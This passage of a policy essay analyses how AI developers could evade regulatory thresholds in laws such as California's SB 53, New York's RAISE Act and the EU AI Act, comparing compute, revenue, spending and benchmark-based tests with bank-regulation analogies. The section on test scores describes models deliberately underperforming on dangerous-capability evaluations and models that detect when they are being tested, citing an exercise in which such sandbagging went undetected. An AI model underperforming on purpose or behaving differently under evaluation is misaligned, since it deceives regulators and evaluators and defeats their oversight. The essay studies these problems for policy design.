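California's SB 53 applies its heavier duties only to developers above both 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. A company earning $2 billion would have to give up three-quarters of its revenue to fall below the revenue threshold, and no company would do that to avoid publishing a safety framework. Keeping its models below 10^26 operations would be far cheaper. The revenue test therefore spares small companies but does not stop large ones from gaming the compute test.

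An earlier version of the bill would have been harder to avoid. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written shortly before the final vote, legislators responded to opponents by raising the revenue threshold from $100 million and excluding foundation models below the compute threshold. They also removed the Attorney General's power to change, by regulation, which developers the law covered.

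New York made a similar change. According to JD Supra, its original law defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for frontier models. A developer could not avoid the spending test by dividing the money among several frontier models. But keeping a model below the frontier definition also removed its cost from the total, so one change could avoid both tests. The amended law uses California's revenue test instead, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

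Anthropic's federal framework covers a developer only if it exceeds the compute threshold and meets either of two financial tests. Having two financial tests makes it difficult to escape coverage on financial grounds, but a large company could still escape by keeping its training compute below the threshold.

The EU AI Act comes closer to an "any" rule, since the Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold on other grounds. But whether it will do so is uncertain. If gaming the count costs G, the duties cost D and the chance of designation is q, gaming pays when

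(1 − q) × D > G

With the earlier figures of $3 million for compute and $10 million for duties, gaming the threshold saves money on average unless the chance of designation is at least 70 percent. No designation is public so far, so a developer could reasonably expect a much lower chance.

### Regulating the developer instead of the model

A law could also apply to companies that do a great deal of AI research, whatever the size of any one model. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a paper from the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, argues for this approach. Its sample rule covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

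A strong argument for regulating companies rather than individual models is that companies change more slowly. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small reasoning model that outperformed many larger models in mathematics and coding but almost certainly fell below the threshold in SB 1047. A law that covered OpenAI would have covered o1-mini however the company trained it. Under such a law, regulators would also not need to decide how to count synthetic data, or whether a model that keeps learning after release is still in training.

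Trimming a training run would no longer help, either. To escape the $1 billion test honestly, a company would have to cut its research so much that it would probably fall behind the frontier. A cut that large wouldn't count as gaming, because it would reduce the actual risk.

Some risks also come from a company's conduct rather than from any one model. An employee might sabotage the company's safety systems, or a foreign government might steal a training method that makes dangerous models cheap. Ball and Ramakrishnan also describe a company with two models, a capable agent that knows no dangerous biology and a weaker model that does. Neither might seem alarming alone, but the two together could be. A law that requires each model to be examined separately could miss this.

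SB 53 only partly follows this approach. Its revenue test applies to the company, but the safety framework it requires covers only the company's models above 10^26 operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest a hybrid in which training one such model would bring the company's other risky activities under the law. A company could still avoid that rule, but only by keeping every model below the threshold.

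### Affiliates, young companies and small teams

A company could try to escape a spending test by dividing its research among several legal entities. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that so few companies work at the frontier that such a reorganisation would be obvious. SB 53 adds the revenue of a developer's affiliates to its own. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines affiliates as companies that control one another or share a controlling owner, directly or through intermediaries.

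If a large technology company owns 30 percent of a young AI developer and supplies all its chips, it has influence over the developer, but SB 53 counts the larger company's revenue only if the arrangement amounts to control, which the law does not define. The two companies may have ordinary commercial reasons for the arrangement, so it would be a less obvious way to avoid the threshold than a set of shell companies.

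Revenue is a particularly poor measure of a young developer. Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024 by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised about $3 billion by spring 2025 without releasing a product. Such a company could train a model with far more than 10^26 operations and still face only the lighter duties under California's SB 53. The law also uses the previous calendar year's revenue, so a company whose annual revenue first exceeds $500 million in 2027 would not face the heavier duties until 2028. Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test works better here because it covers companies without sales and includes planned spending.

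But spending is easier to relabel than revenue. A company might record research as product development or customer support, much as the critics of SB 27 fear companies will relabel research compute. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposes seven principles for accounting standards that would leave less room for this. The standards should also avoid discouraging developers from reducing risks, as they could if spending on safety pushed a company over the threshold.

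Small teams are the most serious gap. Heim and Koessler estimated that a run of 10^25 operations costs $7 million, so a team could train a model at the European threshold for less than 1 percent of Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending figure. If it then released the model openly, anyone could copy and modify it, and lawmakers could not later recall the copies. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that they have no very good answer to dangerous models from behind the frontier, but they suggest investing heavily in making critical infrastructure more resilient. California's legislators left the problem for later, writing in SB 53 that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

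A developer-based test is hard for the largest companies to game, but it leaves out many other developers by design. A law could cover both groups by also applying to models with particular dangerous abilities. The law would then depend on tests of those abilities.

### How test scores go wrong

Most known distortions of AI benchmarks make models look better than they are, because developers want to impress customers. A developer trying to escape regulation would want its model to look worse. These motives partly cancel out, since a company can't easily advertise a model as the best in the world while telling a regulator that it is mediocre. But few customers choose a chatbot for its knowledge of pathogens, so the motives conflict much less on tests of dangerous abilities.

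Contamination occurs when test questions get into a model's training data, by accident or on purpose. In 2025, Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model from Alibaba, the first 60 percent of each question in a public test. It completed the question word for word more than half the time, but never did so on a test published after its release. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, partly because leading models had evidently seen some of its problems and solutions. Contamination would raise a model's index score, so it would not help that model escape regulation. But it could help a rival escape if the inflated score pushed the rival out of the top 10 percent.

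Developers can use selective reporting to raise or lower a score. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 paper that Hooker co-wrote, found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models on Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' votes, before it released Llama 4. Even if 27 versions are equally good, the best result will typically be about two standard errors above the true value by chance. A developer who wanted a low score could report the worst result instead, which would typically be about 4 points below the true value if the standard error were 2 points. Giving the model little time to reason, or no tools, could lower the score much further.

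A model may also underperform on tests, either because its developer trained it to or because it responds differently when it detects a test. In an exercise published in December 2025 by researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute and elsewhere, one team trained some models to do badly on purpose, and another team could not reliably identify them. Further training brought out the hidden abilities, but it also improved some models that had not been trained to underperform, so a regulator relying on it might accuse an innocent company. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 found that models were increasingly able to distinguish tests from real use, so low scores could mislead a regulator even if the developer had done nothing wrong.

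This weakens the case for a set made up mostly of benchmarks. If one method makes a model do badly on tests in general, a developer can game five benchmarks with little more effort than one. Under an "any" rule, the effort needed to game each measure adds up only when the measures fail for different reasons, as compute records and biology tests do. Kaplan's proposed set of measures has some of this variety.

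Ball and Ramakrishnan see a further problem with using dangerous abilities to decide which developers the law covers. A developer would take on new duties only if it found such an ability, which could discourage it from looking. The public currently relies on developers to do much of this testing, so it could end up knowing less about the risks. A law could avoid this by requiring the tests of every developer caught by an easy-to-apply first filter, but developers could then game the filter.

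### Moving the top tenth

Using a percentile adds another way to game the test, because a model's position depends on which other models are ranked. In the earlier invented example of Hooker's index, A scored 82, D 74, B 71 and C 65, and every other model scored lower. The table rounds the number of models in the top tenth down to a whole number.

| Change to the ranking | Models counted | Places in the top tenth | Models selected |
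|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 3 | A, D, B |
| Ten weak models leave | 20 | 2 | A, D |
| Ten weak models join | 40 | 4 | A, D, B, C |
| A's developer adds two near-copies of A | 32 | 3 | A and its copies |

Model B is no longer covered when ten weak models are removed, although its own score stays the same. If B's developer owned those models, it could withdraw them or register them as versions of a single model. In the last row, A's developer still has duties but has freed its two main competitors from theirs. It might have added the copies for ordinary reasons, such as offering a faster version. Counting each family of models once would solve that problem, but regulators would struggle to define a family because developers constantly modify and combine models.

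Gaming by one developer also affects the others. If B's developer lowers B's score from 71 to 64, C moves into third place and takes on duties even though it hasn't changed. C's developer then has a reason to lower C's score. Garcia and colleagues describe the same pressure among banks, whose scores rise when their competitors reduce their business. *Behind the scenes of the beauty contest*, a European Central Bank paper by Behn, Mangiante and colleagues, warns that year-end reductions may distort banks' relative ranking as well as make them all look less important.

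The choice of comparison group can also make gaming harder. The EU's rules on nationally important institutions compare a large bank with much smaller ones from its own country. Garcia and colleagues note that such a bank would have to cut its market share by an unrealistic amount to lower its requirement. Similarly, a leading AI developer ranked against hundreds of small models could hardly fall out of the top tenth, though regulators would also have to examine dozens of unremarkable models. Hobbhahn and colleagues avoid the problem by setting their cut-off at the score of one reference model, so adding or removing other models doesn't move it.

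### Hidden tests, outside evaluators and discretion

Keeping test questions secret makes it harder to train a model on them. Secrecy does much less to prevent deliberate underperformance, because a model can do badly on biology in general without having seen the questions. Secret tests also make it harder for a developer to know in advance whether the law will apply. They cost more, since evaluators have to write new questions whenever the old ones leak or become too easy.

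Bank regulators use a different method against temporary changes. The Federal Reserve (2026) proposed averaging some indicators over time instead of measuring them on a single date, and making the steps between capital requirements less abrupt. ISDA (2026), a derivatives industry body, replied with other associations that derivatives should be averaged monthly rather than daily, because daily figures would include temporary build-ups that banks later cancel out. An AI regulator could similarly test the model versions customers use, on unannounced dates. A developer could then no longer lower the score for just one day, but it could still train the model to always underperform on a particular subject.

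Outside evaluators could choose the settings themselves and report every result. Illinois will require large developers to have annual outside audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026), starting in January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). But these auditors are paid by the company they audit, and they check whether it is complying with the law, not whether there are capable models that the law doesn't cover. California's legislators removed an audit requirement from SB 53 before passing it.

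Regulatory discretion makes gaming riskier because a developer that lowers one measure can't be sure the regulator will ignore the others. Garcia and colleagues want bank supervisors to use more discretion. Naylor and colleagues found that banks just above a boundary reduced their derivatives less than banks just below one. They suggest, but did not test, that banks above a boundary may expect supervisors to move them back up if they fall below it.

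Companies can't game criteria they don't know, but leaving criteria unspecified reduces legal certainty because companies can't plan to meet them. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, wrote in August that the Trump administration was regularly preventing the release of frontier models "based on unspecified criteria". An official could use such criteria to favour one company over another, and a court would have little to review.

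California is still deciding how to balance these aims. On its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the California Department of Technology invited comments on the law's definitions until June 2026. The Carnegie report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) lists which companies to cover as one of the choices that will shape how the state manages risks for years. The review criteria in SB 53, described earlier, leave little room for hidden tests or broad discretion.

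As a compromise, the Basel framework lets supervisors move a bank to a higher requirement than its score indicates, but sets stricter criteria for moving it to a lower one. An AI law could similarly set a fixed threshold and let the regulator cover a developer below it, provided the regulator gives written reasons and the developer can appeal. Developers far below the threshold could still plan with some confidence. Those just below it would have less certainty, but companies gaming the rule would also try to stay just below it.
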